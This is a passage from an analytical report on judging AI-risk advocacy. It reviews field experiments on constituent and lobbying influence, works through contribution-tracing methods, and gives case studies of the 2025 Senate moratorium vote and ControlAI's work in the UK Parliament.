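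How a group asks seems to matter a great deal. Magee also reports an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with the 3,750 members of a health-care reform group. Among members who received a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge, compared with 11% of those whose email quoted their own words from an earlier survey. These people had already joined the group, and the email contained no new argument about health care.

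In July 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, ran an experiment with 119,362 supporters whose members of parliament had not backed one. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues report in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* that 3.4% of the supporters it emailed used its website to write to their MP, compared with 0.1% of those it did not email. The experiment produced about 3,300 extra messages to 346 MPs, or roughly ten each. Stressing urgency made no difference on average. Neither did telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them, though this made previous donors more likely to write.

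The campaign believed it needed only seven more MPs, but Britain left the European Union six months later without a second referendum. The experiment did not measure whether the emails affected MPs, so they may have had some effect. The outcome does show that a campaign can succeed in mobilising people and still fail to achieve its goal.

### From action to attention

People who take action hope others will notice, and they usually reach them through news coverage. The effect of coverage on public discussion is hard to measure because editors choose stories they expect people to discuss anyway. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading 33 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose publication dates at random.

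In each round, between two and five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, and randomly chose one for the outlets to publish in. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

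On the first day, the articles increased posts about the policy area by 19.4%. Over the week they led to 13,166 additional posts, an increase of about 10%. King and colleagues report this as 62.7% because they compare the week's additional posts with the number of posts on a single average day. About 3,300 more people joined the discussion on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from the same users posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts shifted by 2.3 points towards the view in the articles.

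This is a large effect for about three small outlets, but it was gone by the sixth day. Keeping a subject in public discussion would therefore take a steady supply of stories. The researchers chose weeks when they expected little other news in the policy area, so an extra article about AI would probably have less effect in late 2026, when the subject is in the news every day.

Twitter posts only partly measure salience, because someone can post about a subject and still give it no weight when voting. The researchers also did not test whether lawmakers noticed the discussion, which matters to anyone who pays for media coverage in the hope of changing a law.

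### Telling legislators what voters think

Public concern could influence lawmakers simply by becoming known to them, since politicians often misjudge public opinion. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes research by Alexander Furnas in which government officials, lobbyists and media figures assumed the public agreed with them more than it did.

In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether correcting legislators' mistakes about their constituents' opinions changes how they vote. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

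Legislators may have passed the results on to colleagues in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) allowed for this and estimated that the total effect was about twice the measured one. That estimate depends on assumptions about which legislators talk to each other, so the original finding is safer to rely on.

A later, larger attempt failed. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' views. Only 11% looked in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards.

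The two studies measured different things, votes in one and knowledge in the other, but their results probably differ because of how the legislators got the information. New Mexico's legislators received a few figures about proposals they were about to vote on, while those in the other study had to seek out general information that they had no immediate use for. An AI-risk group with a poll showing 80% support should therefore give each legislator the figure for their own district just before a vote. Lawmakers can learn little about their own voters from national polls, which are what most AI groups publish.

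### Constituents and lobbyists

Messages from constituents have changed votes in two state legislatures. In New Hampshire, emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, as Bergan (2023) recalls in *Seeking Policy Impact?*. The average legislator in that experiment received three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that reviews this research. But a New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so that was one email per thousand constituents. At the same rate, a member of Congress would receive about 760.

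In Michigan, researchers worked with a coalition backing a bill for anti-bullying policies in schools. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill and immediately connected those who agreed to help with their legislator's office. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the larger numbers worked no better than 22.

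Lobbyists have been less successful. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists who already had good relationships in the legislatures they lobbied. In the first, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature briefed legislators in their offices about bills to help veterans, while a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research about higher education funding and asked them to support the funding on Twitter.

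The table compares the results. The figures for Camp and colleagues allow for differences between the bills.

| What legislators received | Source | Measure of support | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from constituents | Bergan | Critical votes | +20 |
| Calls from constituents | Bergan | Final vote | +11 to +12 |
| Briefing from a legislative staffer | Camp and colleagues | Co-sponsoring a bill | +4.0 (not distinguishable from zero) |
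| Briefing from a citizen advocate | Camp and colleagues | Co-sponsoring a bill | −1.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Research from college lobbyists, three experiments | Camp and colleagues | Supportive tweets | −1.4, −0.9 and 0 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, but their experiment supports this only weakly. Legislators co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills a staffer briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the comparison group. By chance, however, the staffer was assigned more of the bills that were already popular, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect from 10 percentage points to 4, with a margin of error of about 6. The conclusion relies on an experiment from the year before, in which the same staffer's briefings raised co-sponsorship by about 5 points.

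In an experiment by Alan Yan, summarised by Camp and colleagues, a telephone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but calls from constituents may have done so. The difference is probably partly because only constituents can vote a legislator out.

The measures of success also differed. Hardly any legislators tweeted about college funding, whether or not they received the research. Still, lobbying can affect what legislators tweet. In an experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbying staff raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol. Timing may also matter, since Camp and colleagues tested lobbying on bills already drafted, and lobbyists may have more influence over what goes into a bill than over who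 supports it later. The Center for AI Policy influenced what went into legislation when three of its edits were accepted.

Advocates can learn little from these experiments about long relationships, which many lobbyists consider the main source of their influence. In one part of the study, the college lobbyist contacted some legislators in two successive years. These legislators publicly supported the bills in 1.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for legislators who were never lobbied, but each group had only 85 cases, so the difference is a single tweet.

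### From state bills to Congress

Few people had heard of the Michigan anti-bullying bill, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Bergan expects constituents' messages to have less effect on well-known, polarising issues, where legislators hear from many people and have firmer commitments.

Mass email may have weakened the tactic further. When writing took time, a large volume of mail was a sign that many voters cared. A campaign can now generate another thousand emails at almost no cost. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the number of messages did not affect their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. The paper argues that legislators now pay more attention to whether they trust the source. This is consistent with the Michigan finding that 65 calls had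 no more effect than 22.

Legislators also discount people who disagree with them. In an experiment by Bergan and two colleagues, local officials thought a constituent who emailed them about the minimum wage understood the issue less well if the constituent disagreed with them. Citing a study in the email reduced this effect more than claiming to have read a lot. AI-risk groups that offer supporters a ready-made letter could include a source, or ask supporters to add one.

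*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two state experiments to estimate how many messages it would take to change an outcome in Congress. The median estimate is 2.2 million, with a 90% range from 810,000 to 17 million. At People's Vote's response rate, generating 2.2 million messages would require emailing about 65 million supporters. No group has that many supporters, so the estimate is more useful for small campaigns. According to the post, 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. The 2,000 emails that Siliconversations prompted would have had about a 0.1% chance if they had all gone to Congress about one bill.

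The model rests on two experiments, each on a single bill, and its author assumed smaller effects than they found. If Bergan is right about prominent issues, even these odds are too high for AI. Advocates could test this directly by arranging calls about AI bills to a random half of the legislators in ten states. If 1,500 legislators voted in all, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 5 points, small enough to detect an effect like the one found in Michigan.

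### Does policy follow average opinion?

Experiments on individual votes can't settle whether national policy generally follows public opinion. In the best-known study of that question, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they compared the positions of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

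Gilens and Page found that affluent Americans and organised interest groups, especially business groups, had substantial influence on policy. Once they accounted for both, the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect. Even changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time.

Critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion that ordinary people have no influence. The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes lawmakers are following. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, affluent people got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error on the 53% is about 7 points, so the two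 groups could easily have had equal influence.

Gilens and Page can reply that people who get their way because richer people agree with them are just lucky, and would stop getting it if the richer people changed their minds. This disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem, because neither side disputes how often popular changes fail. Whoever has the influence, 80% support for a policy does not guarantee that it will become law. Other research is no more settled. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a review by Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard in which studies' answers about who has influence depended heavily on their methods.

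Averages over hundreds of proposals may also hide greater responsiveness on the issues that voters care about most. Few voters followed most of the proposals closely, and a lawmaker takes little risk by ignoring opinion on such matters. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 policies across the American states and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on salient issues. This is a correlation, and salient issues differ from obscure ones in other ways. For example, people may start paying attention to an issue because politicians are already fighting over it.

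### Why a large majority can fail

Some arithmetic shows why salience could matter more than the size of a majority. Imagine a district with 300,000 voters who divide as people did in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, with 78% for mandatory safety standards and 8% for no regulation:

| | Prefer standards | Prefer no regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 234,000 | 24,000 |
| Share who would change their vote over it | 0.5% | 10% |
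| Votes at stake | 1,170 | 2,400 |

The shares in the middle row are invented, though 0.5% is in line with the few voters who named AI as their most important issue in October. With these numbers, a lawmaker who backs standards loses more votes than one who opposes them, even though supporters of standards outnumber opponents by almost ten to one. If just over 1% of supporters would change their vote, opposing standards would lose more votes than backing them, without anyone changing their opinion of AI. In this example, a campaign that doubled the issue's salience among people who already agree would therefore achieve more than one that raised support from 78% to 90%.

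Opinion also gives lawmakers less direction than the headline figure suggests. The same poll found that voters preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but preferred that ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Because majorities favoured either standards or a ban, depending on the alternative, a lawmaker can vote against almost any bill and say, with some justification, that voters wanted something else.

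Agreement between Democratic and Republican voters may even reduce the pressure on lawmakers. According to the AI Policy Institute, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. A candidate gains little by attacking an opponent whose voters hold the same view, unless the opponent has visibly voted against such standards.

Bills in Congress are also easy to block. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature, so opponents can stop it at any one of these steps.

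### Data centres on the ballot

In the November 2026 elections, voters in ten states decided directly on 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

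A ballot measure removes the problem of salience, because everyone who votes on it has to consider that one subject and no legislator can let it drop. The results therefore fit the idea that public opposition to AI is real but usually has no way to influence the law. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because the 41 communities are not typical. Measures reach the ballot in places where people already object to a project. Nationally, only a minority supports a local ban when the alternative includes AI safeguards.

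The campaigns against data centres were also mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution rather than existential risk. Restrictions might slow AI development slightly if enough places adopted them, but companies can build elsewhere. Lawmakers can see from the campaigns that voters dislike data centres in their own towns. They could respond by protecting household electricity prices and leave the most powerful AI systems unregulated.

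### Money and the bills in Congress

Political spending could make AI matter to politicians even if few voters rank it highly. Candidates care about who might pay for advertisements against them. Money also helps people get meetings with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Offices were more willing to meet them when the group described them as donors than when it called them constituents, even though none was a well-known or especially large donor.

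In the 2026 midterms, safety-minded and populist committees together outspent the industry's, which makes it harder to blame the lack of AI legislation on the industry's election spending. But that comparison leaves out what companies spend on lobbying, and it doesn't show whether the election money changed any lawmaker's position. The people it helped to elect don't take their seats until January 2027, so their votes can't yet provide evidence.

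Congress has at least begun to propose stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company could release an advanced model.
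- The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models do, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three proposals is law. All would leave stronger state laws in place, as most voters want. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would stop states from regulating AI. The proposals' content is therefore close to public opinion, but support in Congress lags behind. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, while about three-quarters of Republican voters say they prefer mandatory standards to no regulation.

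The salience argument predicts that gap, but other explanations fit too. Republican lawmakers may object to particular provisions that the poll did not mention, such as those on liability. The proposals are also recent, and American laws on difficult subjects often take many years to pass. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law soon afterwards, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months.

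## How to judge what a campaign contributed to a policy

If Congress passes one of these bills, many groups will say they made it happen, and several may be partly right. Evaluators can test such claims by working out what evidence a group's influence would have left, then looking for it. They can often establish that a campaign contributed something, but rarely how much. In 2025, for example, organised opposition probably helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in the US Senate, though nobody has shown whose opposition mattered most. ControlAI has clearly influenced what some British parliamentarians propose, but the government opposes the ban ControlAI wants.

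### Why credit is hard to assign

Most laws follow years of work by many people. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt argue that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. The American health-care law owed something both to Dartmouth College research on controlling costs and to political organisers who were not mainly concerned with health care.

Dividing the credit can be impossible even for someone who knows everything that happened. Suppose a senator will drop a provision if at least two of three groups object, and all three do. The senator would still have dropped it if one group had stayed silent, so no single group made the difference, although together they did. If each group reports a victory to its donors, the donors will count the same victory three times.

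Long delays make yearly progress reports misleading. Congress let openly gay people serve in the military in 2010 after years of persuasion and lawsuits, and in many of those years an evaluator would have found little to report. Early successes can also mislead, because a minor law may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert opponents who had not been paying attention.

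Those opponents also learn. Teles and Schmitt give the example of public-interest lawsuits, which were a powerful new tactic in the 1970s but became less effective as their targets organised and found ways to counter them. Evidence that a tactic worked ten years ago is therefore weak evidence that it works now.

### Judging organisations instead of campaigns

Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is "a craft requiring judgment and tacit knowledge", more like intelligence analysis than a scientific trial. They advise funders to back a wide range of groups and strategies, expect many to fail, and judge the whole collection over as long a period as possible. That period should extend beyond the passage of a law, because later changes can undo it bit by bit, as happened with the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous at the time.

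They would also judge organisations over time instead of single campaigns. A funder would ask whether a group adapts when its plans fail, whether it attracts talented people and whether policymakers take it seriously. Conventional measures such as staff turnover can be misleading, because a group that loses many staff may be helping the whole field by training young advocates for more prominent organisations.

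This approach leaves funders relying on reputation, which may be unreliable. Teles and Schmitt accept that groups competing for money may judge each other too harshly, that friends may be too generous, and that all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. They still think people in a policy network usually know which of their peers do good work. That seems less likely in AI-risk advocacy, where many groups are new and share donors and friends. People who knew the Center for AI Policy well still disagree about why it failed. A new group may also have no reputation to check. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament in December 2024, so a funder who asked about it there would have learned nothing.

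Other evaluators have tried to make these judgements easier to check. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a framework that scores a proposed campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. A funder can at least compare these scores with what happened later. Commenting on Teles and Schmitt's article in the same publication, professional evaluators agreed that advocacy is hard to evaluate but said their field "has more than randomized control trials at its disposal".

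### How to trace a contribution

Two of these other methods are contribution analysis and process tracing. Contribution analysis builds a case that a programme was one of the causes of a result, then looks for weaknesses in that case. Process tracing examines each link between the programme and the result for evidence that would look different if something else had been responsible. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combine the two. An evaluator could apply them to a campaign in five steps:

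1. State the claim narrowly enough that it could be wrong. "We shaped the debate" is too vague to test, but "our briefing persuaded this senator to withdraw her amendment" is not.
2. Write down every link between the campaign and the decision, and every plausible rival explanation.
3. For each link, write down what evidence should exist if the claim is true, and what should exist if it is false. Do this before looking.
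4. Check dated documents, such as drafts, emails and transcripts, and interview the people who made the decision, their staff and the campaign's opponents.
5. Discard the explanations that the evidence contradicts, and say how confident you are in those that remain.

*Process Tracing*, a methods report, adds the task of working out why the programme succeeded and whether the same conditions exist elsewhere.

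Interviewers have to allow for people's motives. Advocates want credit, while lawmakers like to say they made up their own minds. Opponents' accounts are especially useful because opponents usually gain nothing by praising a campaign that beat them, although they may prefer to blame outsiders for a defeat they caused themselves.

Evidence is useful only if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how much each finding should change an evaluator's confidence:

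odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a consumer group persuaded a senator to change her position. The table shows how three possible findings would change that estimate. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

| Finding | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
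|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group sent her its objections before she changed position | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| An internal email from her staff gives the group's analysis as the reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Her public reasons resemble the group's | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

Evaluators call the search for earlier objections a hoop test, because failing it would rule out the claim but passing it adds little support. The internal email would be a "smoking gun". Finding it would nearly prove the claim, but not finding it hardly matters, because such evidence is rare even when a claim is true. Campaigners most often cite the similarity between a lawmaker's words and their own, which is almost no evidence here because she would probably have used similar words without the campaign.

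An evaluator can multiply the strength of several findings only if they are independent. Five allied groups that repeat the same story provide little more evidence than one.

The result is a level of confidence that the campaign contributed, which Befani and Mayne distinguish from measuring its impact. An evaluator could be 95% sure that a group made a difference without knowing whether the difference was large. Ton, Mayne and colleagues suggest ways to gauge how important a contribution was, such as rankings, but a ranking depends on whom the evaluator asks.

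Evaluators have already used these methods on advocacy. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes a version called contribution tracing, using a campaign for universal health care in Ghana as an example. The main advantage of contribution tracing is that evaluators decide in advance what would count as evidence, so they are less likely to notice only evidence in the campaign's favor.

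### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Forty-three states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the proposed ban as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House advisers also backed it.

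Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, describe how the moratorium failed. Senators first rewrote it to apply only to states that wanted certain federal funds. Over the last weekend in June, its sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, worked out a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including child-protection laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of artists' voices. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for removal soon after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

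The opposition was much weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and he had acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out.

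A few senators could decide the vote. Removing the moratorium took 51 votes if the vice-president opposed removal, so even with all 47 Democrats and independents in favour, supporters needed four Republicans. Blackburn was one, and another was Susan Collins of Maine, whom EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists as a third sponsor of the amendment. Dozens of senators joined once the result was clear, so an advocacy group that wants credit has to show that it influenced Blackburn or at least one of the few other Republicans whose votes were in doubt.

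Several groups claimed credit. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the vote a major victory for consumer advocates, civil rights groups, state lawmakers and parents. It counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and more than 130 advocacy groups among the opponents. The Consumer Federation of America wrote in *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) that its members and many others had called their senators. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors".

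The table sets out the evidence on what may have moved Blackburn, including some people who did not claim credit.

| Possible influence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors | Most of them signed a letter against the moratorium, and Blackburn defended state laws in her speech | Governors had objected for weeks, yet she still made a deal with Cruz |
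| Consumer groups | Their members called senators | No published count of calls to her office, or record of when they came |
| Bereaved parents | They wrote to lawmakers the week before, and she spoke about protecting children | She made the deal after they wrote, and it included child-safety language |
| Tennessee's music industry | It had championed the ELVIS Act, and she spoke about protecting entertainers | The deal would have exempted the Act |
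| Senator Cantwell | She attacked the deal publicly, then sponsored the amendment with Blackburn | Blackburn may have decided first and then looked for a partner |

Letters that arrived before the weekend could explain why Blackburn demanded exemptions, but they don't easily explain why she accepted a deal and then dropped it a day or so later. Something that happened in between probably changed her mind. Cantwell's attack is a plausible cause, because she was criticising the compromise itself. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes her as saying the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers".

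Blackburn may also have changed her mind without any outside pressure. She said there were "problems with the language" of the compromise. She or her staff may have read the text more closely and seen, as critics had, that even the exempted laws could lose their exemption if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That would explain why an exemption for the ELVIS Act did not satisfy her. But if an advocacy group pointed the problem out to her, its contribution would have been decisive and almost invisible to the public.

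Cruz, an opponent, blamed "outside interests", but this is weaker evidence than it first appears because he had a reason to blame unpopular outsiders. He listed China, California's Democratic governor and a teachers' union leader, but not the many Republican state officials who opposed him.

Some of the evidence for the consumer groups' influence also comes from one person, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation. The Markup reports his view that pressure from advocacy groups was key, and CalMatters (2025) quotes him from what appears to be the federation's own statement. An evaluator who treated the two articles and the statement as three separate sources would be counting one interested party three times.

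Even the earlier weakening of the moratorium may have had little to do with campaigners. Senators probably tied the moratorium to federal funds because the Senate's rules for budget bills exclude provisions that don't affect spending or revenue.

On this evidence, the opposition as a whole very likely made a difference. Technology companies and White House advisers wanted the moratorium, so without organised resistance it would probably have stayed in the bill. But the public record doesn't show which group mattered, and it gives AI-risk groups little basis for claiming a special role. AI-safety advocates were among the opponents, but Blackburn talked about children, artists and conservatives, not existential risk. To learn more, an evaluator should ask her staff who contacted them on the Monday, get the drafts of the compromise with any comments on them, and separately ask Cruz's staff when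 they knew they had lost her support.

### ControlAI's record in Parliament

ControlAI's work in Britain is easier to trace. Its staff ask the parliamentarians they brief to sign its statement, then to speak publicly and act in Parliament. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group's founder writes that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign.

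lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community wrote the fullest assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Their group collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest that the post declares. By May 2026, 16 months after the campaign began, 125 parliamentarians had signed. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support it signed after a meeting.

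Even if that rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 of the signatures, so roughly 47 people probably signed by email or before their meeting began. Some of them may have needed no persuading. People who accepted a meeting were probably also more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation.

The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, at 94 parliamentarians a year. But 32 of the 125 parliamentarians it recruited sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and only about half of the other 93 are MPs in the House of Commons. ControlAI therefore recruited about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 in about a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 192 in five and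 a half years, or about 35 a year. ControlAI's result is less remarkable than the post suggests, though still respectable for a campaign on a subject that most politicians had never considered.

The meaning of a signature also depends on what the statement asks for. ControlAI's British statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national security but asks only that Britain deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP could sign that without opposing the government. ControlAI's Canadian campaign calls for a prohibition, and a smaller share of the people briefed have supported it. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), a post by ControlAI's representative in Canada, reports more than 135 lawmakers briefed and over 40 public supporters, or about 30%. The stronger demand may explain the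 lower rate, but so may the timing, since the Canadian statement became public only in June 2026.

ControlAI also claims in its *2025 Impact report* to have "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. The evidence for the second is good. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had asked for a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, began by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. He might have spoken without ControlAI's support, but a decision-maker's acknowledgement on the record is much better evidence than the group's own report.

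A warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, is an obvious rival explanation for the first debate. Lord Fairfax of Cameron based his question on that warning, which was about AI systems that might evade human control, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Five days after the second debate, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive, according to Parallel Parliament. To count her question as a result of its work, ControlAI would need evidence that it had briefed her or helped her write it, and that she had not already taken up the subject.

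A debate on a proposal also doesn't mean that peers support it. Of the first five peers to speak after Lord Hunt, two wanted a moratorium, one thought it desirable but impossible in the short term, one thought it unenforceable, and one hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

The strongest evidence of a campaign's contribution is in the text of a bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* opens with almost the same words. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) had reported a day earlier that ControlAI drafted the bill. There is therefore no reasonable doubt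 that ControlAI contributed to the text.

However, bills that individual members introduce without government backing, like this one, rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. ControlAI can fairly claim to have put a ban before Parliament, but not to have changed government policy. Part of the difficulty may be that ControlAI had little access to ministers. In the official records that lgonza examined, it had about one meeting with them about AI, while companies and other supporters of AI had at least 530.

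Some of the 70 signatures may also have had other causes. The day before the letter's date, BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that US lawmakers were calling for new rules after a public warning from an Anthropic researcher. News like that could have led people to sign whom ControlAI had never persuaded.

For any of ControlAI's measures to count as evidence of influence on policy, it would have to predict something closer to a decision.

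| Measure | ControlAI's result in Britain | What it would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from supporters | More than 10,000, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures | More signatures from lawmakers who receive emails than from similar lawmakers who don't |
| Briefings | More than 160 meetings | More signatures from lawmakers invited early than from those still waiting for an invitation |
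| Signatures | 125 | More speeches, amendments and votes for regulation from signers than from similar colleagues, even against their party's wishes |
| Speeches and questions | Two debates and about 20 public statements | A change in what ministers say or propose |
| Bills and amendments | One bill, and one amendment to a cybersecurity bill | Government support, or similar wording in a law |

ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings at almost no cost, because it plans to expand to every G7 country and its small staff can't invite every legislator at once. In a new country, it could put 400 legislators in random order, invite the first 200 to briefings over six months, and then email all 400 to ask them to sign its statement. If 10% of the invited group and 1% of the others signed, the difference would be 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. ControlAI could then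 follow both groups for years and compare what they say and how they vote.

An evaluation should also keep counting a campaign's supporters in parliament after elections. The Conservative Environment Network, another campaign in lgonza's comparison, had more than 130 MPs at its peak but 49 after the 2024 general election. An MP's signature is of little use once they lose their seat, unless they passed their concern on to someone who kept theirs.

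### From reach to enacted text

The closer a measure is to policy, the harder it usually is to find a counterfactual for it. A funder should therefore ask for at least two measures, one with a comparison group and one close to a decision. For a lobbying group, these could be signatures from people invited in random order and dated drafts that show what the group added to a bill. In the table, "easy to game" means that a group can raise the number without bringing a law closer to passing.

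| Measure | Closeness to policy | Ease of gaming | Usual delay | Can a counterfactual be had? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-minutes | Very distant | Easy, by buying cheap views | Hours | Sometimes, by promoting a video in randomly chosen areas |
| Opinion in a recontact survey | Distant | Hard, if outsiders run the survey | Weeks or months | Yes, by randomising who sees the message |
| Messages to lawmakers | Moderate | Easy, with automated email tools | Days | Yes, by randomising which supporters receive the request |
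| Briefings held | Moderate | Easy, by meeting people who already agree | Weeks | Yes for their effects, by inviting lawmakers in random order |
| Lawmakers' signatures | Fairly close | Moderate, by weakening the statement | Months | Yes, by inviting lawmakers in random order |
| Speeches and questions | Fairly close | Moderate, by writing them for existing allies | Months | Sometimes, by following randomly invited lawmakers |
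| Bills and amendments introduced | Close | Moderate, by drafting bills that can't pass | Months or years | Rarely, but dated drafts can show who wrote what |
| Votes | Very close | Hard, though a lopsided result can mislead | Months or years | Sometimes in state legislatures, by randomising who receives calls |
| Enacted text | The policy itself | Hard to change, but easy to claim credit for | Years | Almost never, so evaluators have to trace the process |

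## A worked comparison of one large media success and a steady programme

Funders usually have to choose between trying for one large media success and running a steady programme before they have any of these measures. A simple model can show which unknowns matter most to that choice. With the inputs below, trying for a large success six months before a vote changes slightly more minds on average than a monthly programme if the programme's effects don't accumulate, and far fewer if they do.

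### The model and its inputs

The model treats part of each message's effect as permanent and lets the rest fade:

effect after t weeks = E × (r + (1 − r) × 2^(−t/h))

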